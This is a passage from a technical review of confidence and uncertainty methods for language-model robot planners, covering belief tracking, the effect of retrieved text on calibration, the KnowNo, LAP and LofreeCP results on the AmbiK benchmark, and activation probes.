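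It is harder to judge how much time the predictions save. The abstract says that AEC needs fewer rounds of replanning than other agents, but the paper gives replanning figures only for AEC and its reduced versions. Qu also describes a version that checks every missing fact instead of making predictions, but reports no results for it. Comparing that version with AEC would show whether the predictive model is worth having.

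### A running list of open questions

AEC can only track facts that fit its fixed vocabulary of objects, locations and states. A household robot may be uncertain about other things, such as how the owner wants the food sorted or why things keep disappearing from the table. In *Grounded in Imagination*, Li, Weng and colleagues (2026) present BeliefAct, which keeps a list of such unknowns as questions in ordinary language. Each question has several possible answers, and each answer has a probability, an action that would test it, and a description of what the robot should see if the answer is right.

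For example, the question might be where the chocolate is, with a cabinet and a shelf as possible answers. The robot opens the cabinet expecting to find chocolate, but the cabinet is empty. The model marks the cabinet as refuted, moves its probability to the shelf and sends the robot there next. The same language model writes the questions, adjusts the probabilities and chooses the action, so there is no formula for the updates and no final test like AEC's.

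Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 240 simulated household tasks, half of which involve someone else moving things. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, BeliefAct completed 86.7% of tasks within 200 actions, compared with 82.5% to 85.4% for four other planners. It completed only three more tasks than the best of them, but it was clearly faster, completing 75.0% of tasks within 60 actions, compared with 65.0% to 67.5% for the others.

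With a stronger model, GPT-6.1 Terra, the advantage almost disappeared. BeliefAct completed 211 tasks and a planner with only free-form notes completed 209, and both averaged nearly the same number of actions. A capable model may be able to track missing information without a structured list.

The probabilities were often badly calibrated. In tasks where a visitor moved food around for unknown reasons, the model gave 69 answers a probability of at least 80%, and 45 of them were wrong, even after the robot had seen relevant evidence. On a narrower question about which of three storage places was losing items, it gave 134 answers a probability that high, and none was wrong. The probabilities were still useful, because tasks with outside changes took 49.8 actions on average instead of 44.1 when the researchers removed them and kept only the order of the answers.

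In the storage task, the robot has to put every item away and then declare the job finished once nothing more is about to disappear. BeliefAct failed ten of these tasks by stopping too early. In nine of them, it had not given any storage place a probability above 50% when it stopped. The list correctly showed that the question was still open, but the planner was free to ignore it. A rule like AEC's, which blocks the decision until the robot has settled the question, might have prevented some of these failures.

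### When the record is wrong

Records of a home go out of date whenever someone moves a bowl, and they are incomplete wherever the robot hasn't looked. These errors affect the three systems differently:

| System | A recorded object has moved | An object is present but not recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-aware planner | Gives the instruction a low risk score and sends the robot to the old place | Rejects a valid instruction, or overlooks an ambiguity |
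| AEC | Accepts a plan based on the old location and replans when an action fails | Treats the location as unknown and can send the robot to look |
| BeliefAct | Keeps the old entry until the robot looks again, but can hold other answers open | Adds a question about where the object might be |

The risk-aware planner is the most vulnerable to an incomplete map because it treats anything missing from the map as missing from the home. If the family bought a piano yesterday, the planner rejects an instruction to go to it. If they bought a second office chair, the planner finds only the first on the map and sends the robot there without asking. An incomplete map can therefore cause false confidence as well as false rejections. The planner can only execute, ask or reject, so it cannot send the robot to look for something missing from the map. Sobczak and colleagues acknowledge that they tested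 it in one unchanging home with no perception errors.

AEC handles gaps in its record well but old entries less well. Its grounded store does not distinguish between a bowl the robot saw ten seconds ago and one it saw before the family had breakfast, and both count as facts in the final test. The guarantee would have to include the chance that someone has moved the bowl since, which grows with time.

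BeliefAct uses a map with the same weakness, but its questions can help it recover. In one task, the model first inferred that a visitor was leaving the food alone. While looking for a chocolate bar in the garden, the robot found a waffle that it had already put on the breakfast table. The model then inferred that the visitor was moving food from that table to the garden, and used this to find the other missing items.

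Several other systems show how much correcting the record matters. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a robot that updated its map while moving succeeded in 70% of trials that involved picking up and delivering objects in changing rooms, compared with 30% for one with a fixed map. These were two different systems, so the map may not explain the whole gap. *VLM-DEWM* (2026) describes a planner whose fixed record still listed an object as being in the gripper after the object had fallen to the floor. The planner repeated impossible actions until it ran out of time.

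*HSGNav* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best-controlled evidence. Its simulated robot remembers which small objects it has seen on which pieces of furniture. When it reaches a remembered place, it takes new pictures to check that the object is still there. If the object is gone, the robot deletes the record. In 42 searches for objects that had moved, the robot succeeded in 57.1% with this method. It succeeded in 50.0% when it checked but kept the outdated record, and in 28.6% when it didn't check.

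Refuted records do more harm as they accumulate. In a separate test with 51 sequences of moves, the version that kept these records matched the full system's 82.4% success rate after the first move. After the third move, it succeeded 60.8% of the time, compared with 78.4% for the full system. In a final search for an object that had not moved again, 27.5% of the time the version that kept refuted records returned to a place it had already found empty, compared with 3.9% for the full system. Deleting records is also risky, because the verification step was right only 86.8% of the time. But when the robot wrongly deleted a record, new observations restored the information in 93.3% of cases.

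A system can also require the planner to keep its record current. In *CarryOn* (2026), after a surprising observation, the program rejects the next plan unless it includes an update to the record. In one example, the record listed a Rubik's cube on a garage bench, but the cube was on the dining table. The robot checked the bench, corrected the entry and found the cube. On the next request, it went straight to the table.

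A robot's notes about an error can also affect its later decisions. *NavHarness* (2026) describes a navigation agent whose saved locations were wrong because the origin of its map had shifted. The agent worked out the cause three times, but in its note for later it recorded only the remedy, which was to ignore the route preview. It then wasted steps because it distrusted previews even when the map was usable again. Recording the cause as well would have let the agent recognise when the warning no longer applied.

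## What retrieved text does to a model's confidence

A planner that reads a note about metal in microwaves should become more confident in choosing the plastic bowl. But extra text in the prompt can make a language model more confident even when the text doesn't help. Researchers have measured this mostly in question answering, where a program searches a collection such as Wikipedia and adds the passages it finds to the prompt. The right answers are known, so they can easily check whether accuracy rises with confidence.

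### How uncertainty should respond to a passage

Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, propose five axioms for how a model's uncertainty should change when it receives a passage. The axioms assume that the passage is true. For example, if a planner chooses the metal bowl both before and after reading that metal is unsafe in a microwave, its uncertainty should rise. If the passage is instead about soft drinks and the choice stays the same, its uncertainty should stay about the same.

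They tested Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on roughly 3,000 questions from each of three question sets, sampling ten answers per question. The table shows three of their uncertainty measures for Llama 2 on real Google queries. Predictive entropy is high when the sampled answers have low probabilities. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning before computing entropy. The third measure roughly counts the distinct meanings among the ten answers, without using probabilities. The first four rows use passages that annotators had linked to the correct answer, and the last row uses random passages.

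| Model's answer | Passage | Uncertainty should | Predictive entropy | Semantic entropy | Distinct meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Supports it | fall | 1.55 → 1.16 | 4.80 → 3.82 | 2.17 → 1.11 |
| Stays the same | Contradicts it | rise | 2.23 → 2.19 | 5.57 → 4.84 | 2.34 → 1.22 |
| Changes | Supports the new answer | fall | 2.01 → 0.85 | 5.50 → 3.54 | 3.55 → 1.16 |
| Changes | Contradicts the new answer | rise | 1.60 → 1.69 | 4.92 → 4.50 | 2.23 → 1.37 |
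| Stays the same | Unrelated | stay level | 2.07 → 2.25 | 5.25 → 5.47 | 2.21 → 2.45 |

All three uncertainty measures fell when the passage supported the answer, as they should. But when the model kept a wrong answer that the passage contradicted, its ten answers agreed more than before. Predictive entropy did slightly better than the others, and on trivia questions it rose clearly when the model switched to a wrong answer. None of the measures that Soudani and colleagues tested satisfied all five axioms.

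They counted an answer as wrong unless it matched the reference word for word, so some of the "contradicted" answers were probably right. But they reached the same conclusion when a separate model judged whether the passage contradicted the answer.

Random passages often lowered uncertainty too. On questions about lesser-known people and things, the number of distinct meanings in Mistral's answers fell from 4.18 with no passage to 1.08 with either a random passage or the correct one. Part of this drop may come from the prompts, because only those with passages included an instruction to answer in at most ten tokens, and short answers can vary less. But the random and correct passages were used with the same prompt, and the number of meanings did not distinguish between them.

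The effect was not universal, since a random passage raised predictive entropy for both models on trivia questions. With Llama 2 on the lesser-known topics, semantic entropy fell from 4.86 to 4.37 overall but rose from 3.90 to 4.32 on questions where the answer stayed the same. The overall drop must therefore have come from questions where the passage changed the answer, which is more worrying for a robot.

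Soudani and colleagues partly fixed the problem by having a separate fact-checking model score how well the passage supports the answer. They multiplied the uncertainty by a factor that depends mainly on this score. With their best settings, the factor for an answer that the passage leaves unchanged is 0.20 if the passage fully supports it and 1.15 if the passage gives no support. On the Google queries, this raised the ROC-AUC of semantic entropy from 0.67 to 0.76. The method requires answers both with and without the passage. It also assumes the passage is true, so a false note in favour of the metal bowl would make the planner more confident in that choice.

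### Stated confidence and copied words

Unhelpful retrieved text can also make a model's stated confidence less reliable. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models a correct passage, either alone or with two unhelpful ones, and asked for an answer and a confidence level. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average calibration error was 0.09 with the correct passage alone. It rose to about 0.14 when the added passages were on topic but didn't answer the question, to about 0.16 when they were irrelevant, and to between 0.45 and 0.53 when they supported a wrong answer.

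Irrelevant passages raised the model's average confidence. Contradictory passages left its confidence about the same but made it wrong far more often. Contradictory passages also badly misled a DeepSeek reasoning model of similar size, but irrelevant ones raised its calibration error only from 0.11 to about 0.12.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a model should ignore irrelevant passages, and rely on its own knowledge if the passages conflict or none of them helps. Putting these rules in the prompt improved calibration by a third to two-thirds as much as fine-tuning did, but it made the ranking worse for three of four models. The rule about conflicts also suits robots poorly. If two stored entries conflict about whether a bowl is safe to microwave, the knowledge base may have been meant to correct the planner's own knowledge, so asking the user would be safer.

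The models in both studies are small and fairly old, but larger commercial models have shown the same pattern. In *Look It Up* (2025), the tested models' stated confidence was reasonably well calibrated without web search. Adding search made the models more accurate but systematically overconfident.

Output probabilities can also rise because a model copies phrases from its prompt. It gives the copied tokens high probabilities even if the phrase doesn't help answer the question. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) measured this in agents that search repeatedly before answering. For two of the model families, more than 80% of the generated tokens were copies. Across 20 combinations of models and question sets, confidence based on token probabilities was 82% to 97% of its peak value on impossible questions. IntroPlan bases its score on the probability of a single letter, so copied phrases can't raise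 the score directly, but they could raise it indirectly if the model copies a stored rationale and then picks the letter that matches it.

### When the text doesn't settle the question

A planner that lacks the information it needs should ask or refuse, but retrieved text can make it less likely to do either. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a text sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite answer. When they added retrieved text, the share of questions that models declined to answer fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and only from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o.

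Fewer refusals are an improvement if the retrieved text contains the answer. To study cases where it doesn't, Joren and colleagues labelled 115 difficult examples by hand and found that the text was insufficient in 52.

| Model | Wrong, text sufficient | Wrong, text insufficient | Declined, text insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
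| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% |

Claude rarely gave a wrong answer when the retrieved text was sufficient, but it gave wrong answers to more than a third of the questions where the text was insufficient. This part of the study has no results without retrieval, so it doesn't show that the text caused the errors. All five models are also long out of date.

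Refusing to answer whenever the retrieved text is insufficient would be too strict, because on larger question sets the leading models got 35% to 62% of such questions right. Sometimes they could answer without the text, and sometimes the text supplied one missing piece. Joren and colleagues had more success with a simple statistical model that combined the language model's own confidence with a label for whether the text was sufficient. At the same number of answered questions, this raised the share of correct answers by up to 10% over confidence alone, though in one case the label did not help.

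This definition of sufficient text would need changing for a robot. In one example, the question is "What sport does Mia play?", and the text mentions one Mia who plays basketball and another who plays volleyball. The text counts as sufficient because it has an answer for whichever Mia the user means. By the same reasoning, a description of a counter with a Coke and a Pepsi would be sufficient for "bring me a soda", although the robot still needs to ask which one.

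*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search improved accuracy on answerable questions but made models less likely to decline unanswerable ones. Models declined more often when the retrieved text included negative evidence. The second finding is a reason to store examples in which the right response is to ask or refuse, as IntroPlan does.

### Retrieving only when unsure

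If retrieved text can mislead a model, one option is to leave it out when the model is already confident. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, tested this with a language model that judges whether another model's answer to a question is correct. The system works as follows:

1. The judge says "True" or "False" using only its own knowledge. The program calculates its uncertainty from the probabilities of the two words and accepts the verdict if the uncertainty is below a first threshold.
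2. Otherwise, the program retrieves three web results, and the judge decides again with these in the prompt.
3. The program accepts the second verdict if its uncertainty is below a second threshold. If not, the system abstains.

The program uses questions with known answers to look for the pair of thresholds that accepts the most verdicts while keeping the error rate among accepted verdicts below a chosen limit. To allow for chance, it uses an upper confidence bound on the error rate instead of the measured rate. For example, if 10 of 100 accepted verdicts are wrong, the 95% upper bound is about 16.4%. With 100 wrong out of 1,000, it is about 11.7%.

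Badshah and colleagues limit errors among the accepted decisions, which for a robot would be the over-step rate. This limit is more useful for a robot than KnowNo's, which covers all tasks together.

On one set of Google queries, with Qwen3 8B as the judge and errors limited to 20%, retrieval raised the share of accepted verdicts from 7% to 82%. Much of this gain came from higher accuracy, not better confidence estimates. With search results, the judge was right on 79% of these questions, so the system had to reject only a few verdicts to get below 20% errors. With errors limited to 10%, it accepted just 2% of verdicts, which suggests that the judge's confidence was a poor guide to which verdicts were most reliable.

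A control experiment raises another doubt. Badshah and colleagues also ran the second step with the space for search results left empty. These are the shares of verdicts accepted at a 20% error limit:

| Questions | First step only | Second step, no results | Second step, with results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 59% | 83% | 100% |
| Questions needing several facts | 5% | 57% | 74% |

On the harder questions, most of the gain appeared without retrieved evidence. (The paper's text gives the best result without evidence as 7%, but its table shows 57%.) The new prompt may have made the judge more likely to reject unsupported answers. A study of retrieval in robot planners should include the same no-evidence control, because changing the prompt can alter confidence by itself.

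The guarantee also has a gap, because the confidence bound is valid for one pair of thresholds chosen in advance, but the program tries many pairs and keeps the best. A stricter version that corrects for trying many pairs accepted only 5% of verdicts on the Google queries, instead of 82%. Badshah and colleagues consider the correction far too cautious, and the average error rate in their tests stayed below the limit without it. The rate also stayed below the limit when they repeated the web searches for two question sets three months later, although more than half of the pages had changed.

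Retrieval raised the judge's uncertainty on 14% to 29% of questions, often because the results were only partly relevant or contradicted each other. The second threshold lets the system abstain in these cases. It helps less when a poor search result makes the judge confidently wrong.

The first threshold has a similar weakness. A planner that is 99% sure the metal bowl belongs in the microwave would act without retrieving the note about metal. Calibration limits how often such mistakes happen, but it can't prevent any particular one. Skipping a web search saves time and money, but skipping a lookup of three entries in a local knowledge base saves little of either. For a household robot, it probably makes more sense to retrieve every time, at least for tasks that involve heat or electricity.

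### From passages to worked examples

Planners such as IntroPlan retrieve examples of reasoning about other scenes rather than passages that contain the answer, so an example can be true and still lead to the wrong action. Suppose a stored entry is about putting a bowl in the oven. Only the metal bowl is labeled as valid, and the rationale is that plastic melts while metal withstands heat. A planner that retrieves this entry for "place the bowl in the microwave" might apply the same reasoning and choose the metal bowl. The probabilities below are invented, and the threshold is 0.15 throughout.

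| Retrieved entry | Plastic bowl | Metal bowl | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.38 | Asks which bowl to use |
| Metal in a microwave | 0.91 | 0.05 | Microwaves the plastic bowl |
| Metal in an oven | 0.06 | 0.90 | Microwaves the metal bowl |

Without retrieval, the robot would have asked, but the oven entry removes its uncertainty and leads it to the dangerous choice. This is an inference from the question-answering results, and no robot study appears to have tested it. The size of the effect is also unclear. If the oven entry acts like a passage merely on the right topic, the harm might be modest, as it was for Llama 3.1 8B. But the entry favours a specific wrong action, so it could act more like a contradictory passage.

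A retrieved example can also mislead a planner when its instruction is identical to the current one, because IntroPlan searches by instruction alone. If the counter holds two plastic bowls and the retrieved entry has only one valid action, a planner that copies it would pick one of the bowls when it should ask, though this too is an inference.

IntroPlan's results are somewhat reassuring. It asked about ambiguous instructions more often than KnowNo did, so its examples did not make the planner more confident in every case. But many test tasks probably had close matches in the knowledge base, so the results provide little evidence about what happens when the nearest entry is a poor match.

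There is more direct evidence that agents repeat mistakes from retrieved examples. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) tested a driving agent that retrieves records of earlier drives. The agent did worse than a version with error-free records, whichever method was used to choose which drives to store. The study measured performance, not confidence. If an agent also saves its new attempts, mistakes can spread to later tasks. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how mistakes can also enter the general lessons that agents write from experience. IntroPlan avoids this particular problem because people label its entries and the planner doesn't add its own decisions.

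An entry can have a correct answer but an unhelpful rationale. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) introduced a set of 26,391 questions for testing models on worked examples with correct answers but irrelevant or false statements in the reasoning. The oven rationale would count as irrelevant in this test if someone had stored it with a microwave task.

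Calibration protects a robot from poor matches only if they are about as common in the calibration tasks as in the home. A new appliance makes them more common in the home, because the knowledge base has no entries about it and every match for it is poor. Requiring a minimum similarity would filter out completely unrelated entries, but it would probably not stop the robot from using an entry about "put the bowl in the oven" for "put the bowl in the microwave", since the two are worded almost identically. CURE's measure of novelty takes the scene and the plan into account, but it might not separate these two either. A more promising check is to have a second model judge whether the stored reason applies to the appliance and objects in front of the robot.

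Researchers could test a planner for false confidence fairly simply. They could run the same scenes, including ambiguous ones like the Coke and the Pepsi, with a matching entry, an unrelated one, a misleading one and no entry, then compare the probabilities of the option letters with the valid actions.

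## Several confidence methods tested on the same tasks

Developers need results from the same tasks to choose between confidence methods. *AmbiK*, a 2025 dataset, pairs 1,000 ambiguous kitchen instructions with clear versions, so researchers can test whether a planner becomes less certain when only the ambiguity changes.

### Pairs of kitchen instructions

The researchers sorted foods and kitchen items into groups of similar things, such as yogurts, and built each scene by drawing at least three items from each of several groups. One language model wrote a clear task for the scene, and another made it ambiguous by changing as few words as possible. Three people then checked the results. In one pair, the robot has to pour coffee into "a ceramic mug" in the clear version and "a mug" in the ambiguous one, and the kitchen has both a ceramic mug and a glass one.

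The ambiguous tasks fall into three types, according to what would resolve them:

- **Preferences** (42%): only the user can say which mug they want, so the robot should ask.
- **Common sense** (42.5%): the robot should work out for itself that a toaster is the right appliance for toasting bread.
- **Safety** (15.5%): the robot should choose a microwave-safe plate without asking.

Preferences are a form of task ambiguity, while the other two types mostly involve epistemic uncertainty. AmbiK would therefore be a good test of retrieved knowledge, which should reduce the planner's questions about toasters and plates but not about mugs. However, the researchers tested no retrieval-based method. They cite IntroPlan but tested only KnowNo, the sampling method LofreeCP, the simple baselines Binary and No Help, and a planner called LAP.

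### Asking whether an action is possible and safe

LAP, which Mullen and Manocha (2024), in *LBAP*, introduced, adds a feasibility check to KnowNo's letter probabilities. (Mullen and Manocha renamed the system LBAP in a 2025 revision that presents it as Bayesian inference.) For each candidate action, the program describes the scene to the language model and asks, "Is this possible and safe given the provided knowledge of the scene?" It then multiplies the probability of the action's letter, $p^*(y)$, by the probability of the answer "True", $a(y)$:

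$$p(y) = p^*(y)\,a(y)$$

The program compares these products with a threshold, as in KnowNo. Here are invented probabilities with a threshold of 0.15:

| Request | Option | Letter | "True" | Product | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl in the microwave | Plastic bowl | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.52 | yes |
| Bowl in the microwave | Metal bowl | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.02 | no |
| Bring me a soda | Coke | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.49 | yes |
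| Bring me a soda | Pepsi | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.44 | yes |

The check correctly removes the doubt about the bowls and leaves the doubt about the sodas. It can also make the robot ask a question when it would otherwise be wrongly confident. If the letter probabilities were 0.90 for the metal bowl and 0.08 for the plastic one, both products would be below 0.15, and the robot would ask because no option remained.

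LAP retrieves nothing, so the check relies mainly on what the model learned in training. A model that had learned that metal is safe in microwaves would probably make the same mistake in both steps. In this case, though, the prompt supplies the answer, because one of its fixed examples is a metal bowl going into a microwave, with the answer "False".

A simpler version of the check doesn't use the language model. It scores an action 1 if every object the action mentions is on the list of detected objects, and 0 otherwise. This eliminates actions that involve invented objects, but it can't identify dangerous actions.

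Mullen and Manocha tested LAP with GPT-4 on KnowNo's tasks. In the kitchen, they used both checks. The robot there had wheels but no arm, so a person loaded the objects it chose. At a planning success rate of 70%, LAP asked for help on 42% of tasks, compared with 63% for KnowNo. On the simulated tabletop, the object-list check alone reduced the help rate from 30.1% to 8.9% at 60% success, and it did slightly better than asking about feasibility. Much of the tabletop gain therefore seems to come from catching invented objects. LAP also beat KnowNo with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo.

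### No method asked at the right times

The AmbiK researchers calibrated the conformal methods on 100 tasks with a target of 80% success, and tested on 800. An ideal planner would ask about every preference task and nothing else. These are the help rates:

| Method | Model | Clear | Preferences | Common sense | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KnowNo | Llama 2 7B | 58% | 56% | 54% | 56% |
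| KnowNo | Llama 3 8B | 52% | 50% | 52% | 52% |
| LAP | Llama 3 8B | 8% | 8% | 9% | 8% |
| LofreeCP | GPT-3.5 | 34% | 24% | 40% | 26% |
| LofreeCP | GPT-4 | 22% | 18% | 27% | 19% |
| LofreeCP | Llama 2 7B | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| LofreeCP | Llama 3 8B | 75% | 77% | 77% | 81% |

LAP never asked with the other three models. No method asked noticeably more often about preferences than about clear tasks, and LofreeCP with GPT-3.5 asked less often about preferences.

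The researchers conclude that output probabilities are probably a poor approximation of uncertainty. They point out that the GPT models gave nearly all the probability to one option, and that Binary, which doesn't use probabilities, often identified the user's intention better. They measured this by the share of keywords from the intended action that appeared in the planner's options. With GPT-4 on clear tasks, Binary's options included 69% of the keywords, compared with 9% for KnowNo.

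These numbers are hard to trust. Binary and No Help both have the model propose a single action, so they should cover about the same share of keywords, but No Help scored zero with every model. LAP with GPT-3.5 covered 41% of the keywords on clear tasks in one table and 2% in another. KnowNo with GPT-3.5 had a help rate of zero, which implies that it never kept more than one option. If so, it could not have kept more options for the ambiguous version of a task than for the clear one, yet it is reported to have done so 27% of the time.

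A check on KnowNo's own kitchen tasks raises further doubts about how the researchers implemented LAP. They roughly reproduced KnowNo's original results, but LAP succeeded on only 17% of tasks and asked about 31%. They say they couldn't compare this with the original LAP results because Mullen and Manocha used only the tabletop, but the LAP paper includes the kitchen tasks too. The stronger model in Mullen and Manocha's main test can't fully explain the gap, since LAP also beat KnowNo with GPT-3.5 Turbo there. AmbiK is well designed, but these first results are weak evidence about which confidence method works best.

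The language models are also old, although some newer ones still rarely hold back when they should. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) gave planners images of real scenes with 6,069 instructions that were ambiguous, impossible or based on a false assumption. The best planner, Gemini 2.5 Flash, declined to act or asked for clarification on 39.0% of them, and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model built for robots, did so on 16.5%. Better prompts raised the Gemini Robotics figure to 93.6%. But planners should decline or ask about every instruction in this benchmark, so one that refused everything would score 100%. Clear versions of the instructions, like those in AmbiK, are needed to show whether the prompts improved the model's judgment or just made it more reluctant to act. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that its judgment improved.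 In that paper's tests of robots that answer questions about their surroundings, prompting and further training brought only superficial gains, because the models relied on cues in the wording and not on what they saw.

### Reading confidence from activations

A language model's internal activations may contain information about its reliability that doesn't appear in its output. To find out, researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts something about the task from the activations.

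Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, tested this on coding agents. The agents had up to ten turns to complete 200 tasks in a Linux shell, 1,014 database queries and 971 Python exercises. Automated checks determined whether they had succeeded. The study compared four signals:

- **Average token probability** over everything the agent wrote.
- **Token-probability patterns**, 48 features that describe how the probabilities change during the run.
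- **Activation movement**, 28 features that describe how the model's internal state changes from step to step.
- **Action activations**, the internal state at the end of each action, averaged over the run.

For each signal, the researchers trained a classifier on runs labelled as successes or failures, then tested it on other runs. The table gives the ROC-AUC, averaged over three open-weight models with 6.7 to 14 billion parameters.

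| Signal | Shell | Database | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Token-probability patterns | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Activation movement | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Action activations | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

Action activations did best on all three kinds of task. But activation movement and token-probability patterns both averaged 0.70, so access to the model's internal state doesn't guarantee a better signal. Mammen and colleagues conclude that activations are also more reliable than generated text and attention statistics, but both of their baselines use token probabilities, and they didn't test stated confidence, repeated sampling or attention statistics.

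For DeepSeek-Coder on shell tasks, the average token probability was well calibrated but did not rank successes above failures. Its calibration error was 0.006, the lowest of the four signals, and its ROC-AUC was 0.48, about the same as chance. The agent succeeded on 22.5% of these tasks, so a classifier could get similar scores by reporting about 22.5% confidence every time.

Action activations probably partly reflect simpler things, such as how long the run has lasted. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Mammen and colleagues don't report that baseline. They also average activations over the whole run, so their scores measure how well the probe judges a finished run. But a robot needs a warning before it puts the metal bowl in the microwave.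 The probe is fast enough to run before each action, but they don't test its accuracy at that point.

### Detecting an error without predicting failure

A probe can also detect an error without indicating whether the model will fail. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave small Llama and Qwen models arithmetic problems with two to four steps. In some problems, they replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one, for example by adding 1 to it or multiplying it by 10. They then trained a probe to tell the altered problems from the originals.

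The probe detected the planted errors almost perfectly, with a ROC-AUC of at least 0.985 for all five model versions. The best signal from token probabilities reached 0.57 to 0.69. The models' answers gave no warning of the errors. The four versions without extended reasoning each gave 258 answers and never expressed doubt. When the prompt required a confidence score, they gave almost only very high or very low values, and answers with high scores were wrong about as often as answers with low scores.

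But the probe couldn't predict which planted errors would lead to a wrong final answer (ROC-AUC between 0.47 and 0.53), because it reacted to nearly every planted error, including those from which the model recovered.

These failure results come from few cases because Goel and colleagues counted a failure only if the model solved the original problem and then got the altered one wrong. The reported percentages imply 86 original problems per model, of which the ordinary models solved 20 to 27. With so few possible failures, each ROC-AUC has a margin of error of at least 0.13. All five were close to 0.5, so the probe is unlikely to be a strong predictor of failure, but it could be a weak one.

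The two studies are compatible because Mammen and colleagues trained their probes on success and failure, while Goel and colleagues trained theirs to detect altered text. A developer who wants a probe to predict failed plans should therefore train it on plans with known outcomes, as CURE does with the activations of a Llama model. For the same reason, a probe that detects a false note in a robot's knowledge base wouldn't necessarily predict whether the note will make the plan fail.

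The signals also need different access to the model and different labelled data:

| Signal | Access to the model | Labelled data |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text output | None |
| LofreeCP | Text output from many runs | Calibration tasks |
| KnowNo | Probabilities of the answer letters | Calibration tasks |
| LAP | As for KnowNo, plus the probability of "True" for each option | Tasks to set the threshold |
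| Token-probability patterns | Probability of every generated token | Runs labelled as successes or failures |
| Activation probes | Internal activations | Examples of whatever the probe should detect |

Companies that offer models online rarely provide activations, so probes mostly require open-weight models. CURE's approach partly avoids this restriction, because a developer can feed a closed model's plan to an open-weight model and read that model's activations. However, these activations would reflect how the open-weight model processes the plan, and might miss uncertainty specific to the planner.

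### Why the scores don't form one ranking

The ROC-AUC of 0.77 for CURE in the kitchen and the 0.82 for action activations on database tasks come from tests that measure different things, so the higher score is not evidence that activations work better.

Researchers disagree about what counts as success. If a planner keeps both the Coke and the Pepsi as options, that is a success under KnowNo's measure, but it would be a failure half the time in a test that scores only the planner's first choice. Whether high confidence is justified therefore depends on the definition. In the example with the metal and plastic bowls, Ren and colleagues want the robot to ask, but asking is a mistake under AmbiK's rules for safety tasks.

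The share of tasks that succeed, known as the base rate, also affects many scores. In the study by Mammen and colleagues, the largest model succeeded on 71.3% of database tasks and 33.5% of shell tasks. A method that always reported 71.3% confidence would have a calibration error of zero on the database tasks and 0.38 on the shell tasks. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) avoids such differences by computing its scores on sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. This makes comparisons fairer but can distort calibration. A planner that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time will look overconfident by 40 percentage points on a set where half the answers are wrong.

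ROC-AUC doesn't depend directly on the base rate, but it depends on how easy the failures are to recognise. A test full of impossible requests will produce higher scores than one with subtle failures. Help rates also depend on the tasks. LAP's 42% help rate in the kitchen can't be compared with IntroPlan's 1% on clear instructions, because many of LAP's test tasks were ambiguous.

Some methods produce a set of actions and others a number, so comparing them requires converting one of the outputs. The result depends on how the researchers convert it, which may explain IntroPlan's low score in the CURE comparison. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) scores ranking, calibration and coverage separately.

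Even within one study, how methods rank can depend on the setup. *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (2026) compared many uncertainty measures for automatic grading and found none that was best across all models, tasks and settings. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) found that the source of the labels and the value assigned to different outcomes can change which agent ranks first.

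Comparisons are most useful when the same researchers run every method with the same model, tasks and definition of success, and first reproduce each method's published results. By that standard, LAP's lead over KnowNo in Mullen and Manocha's experiments is more informative than LAP's poor results on AmbiK, although LAP is their own method and they had an interest in it doing well. None of the comparisons in this section includes retrieved knowledge, so they can't show whether using it would work better than a feasibility check or an activation probe.
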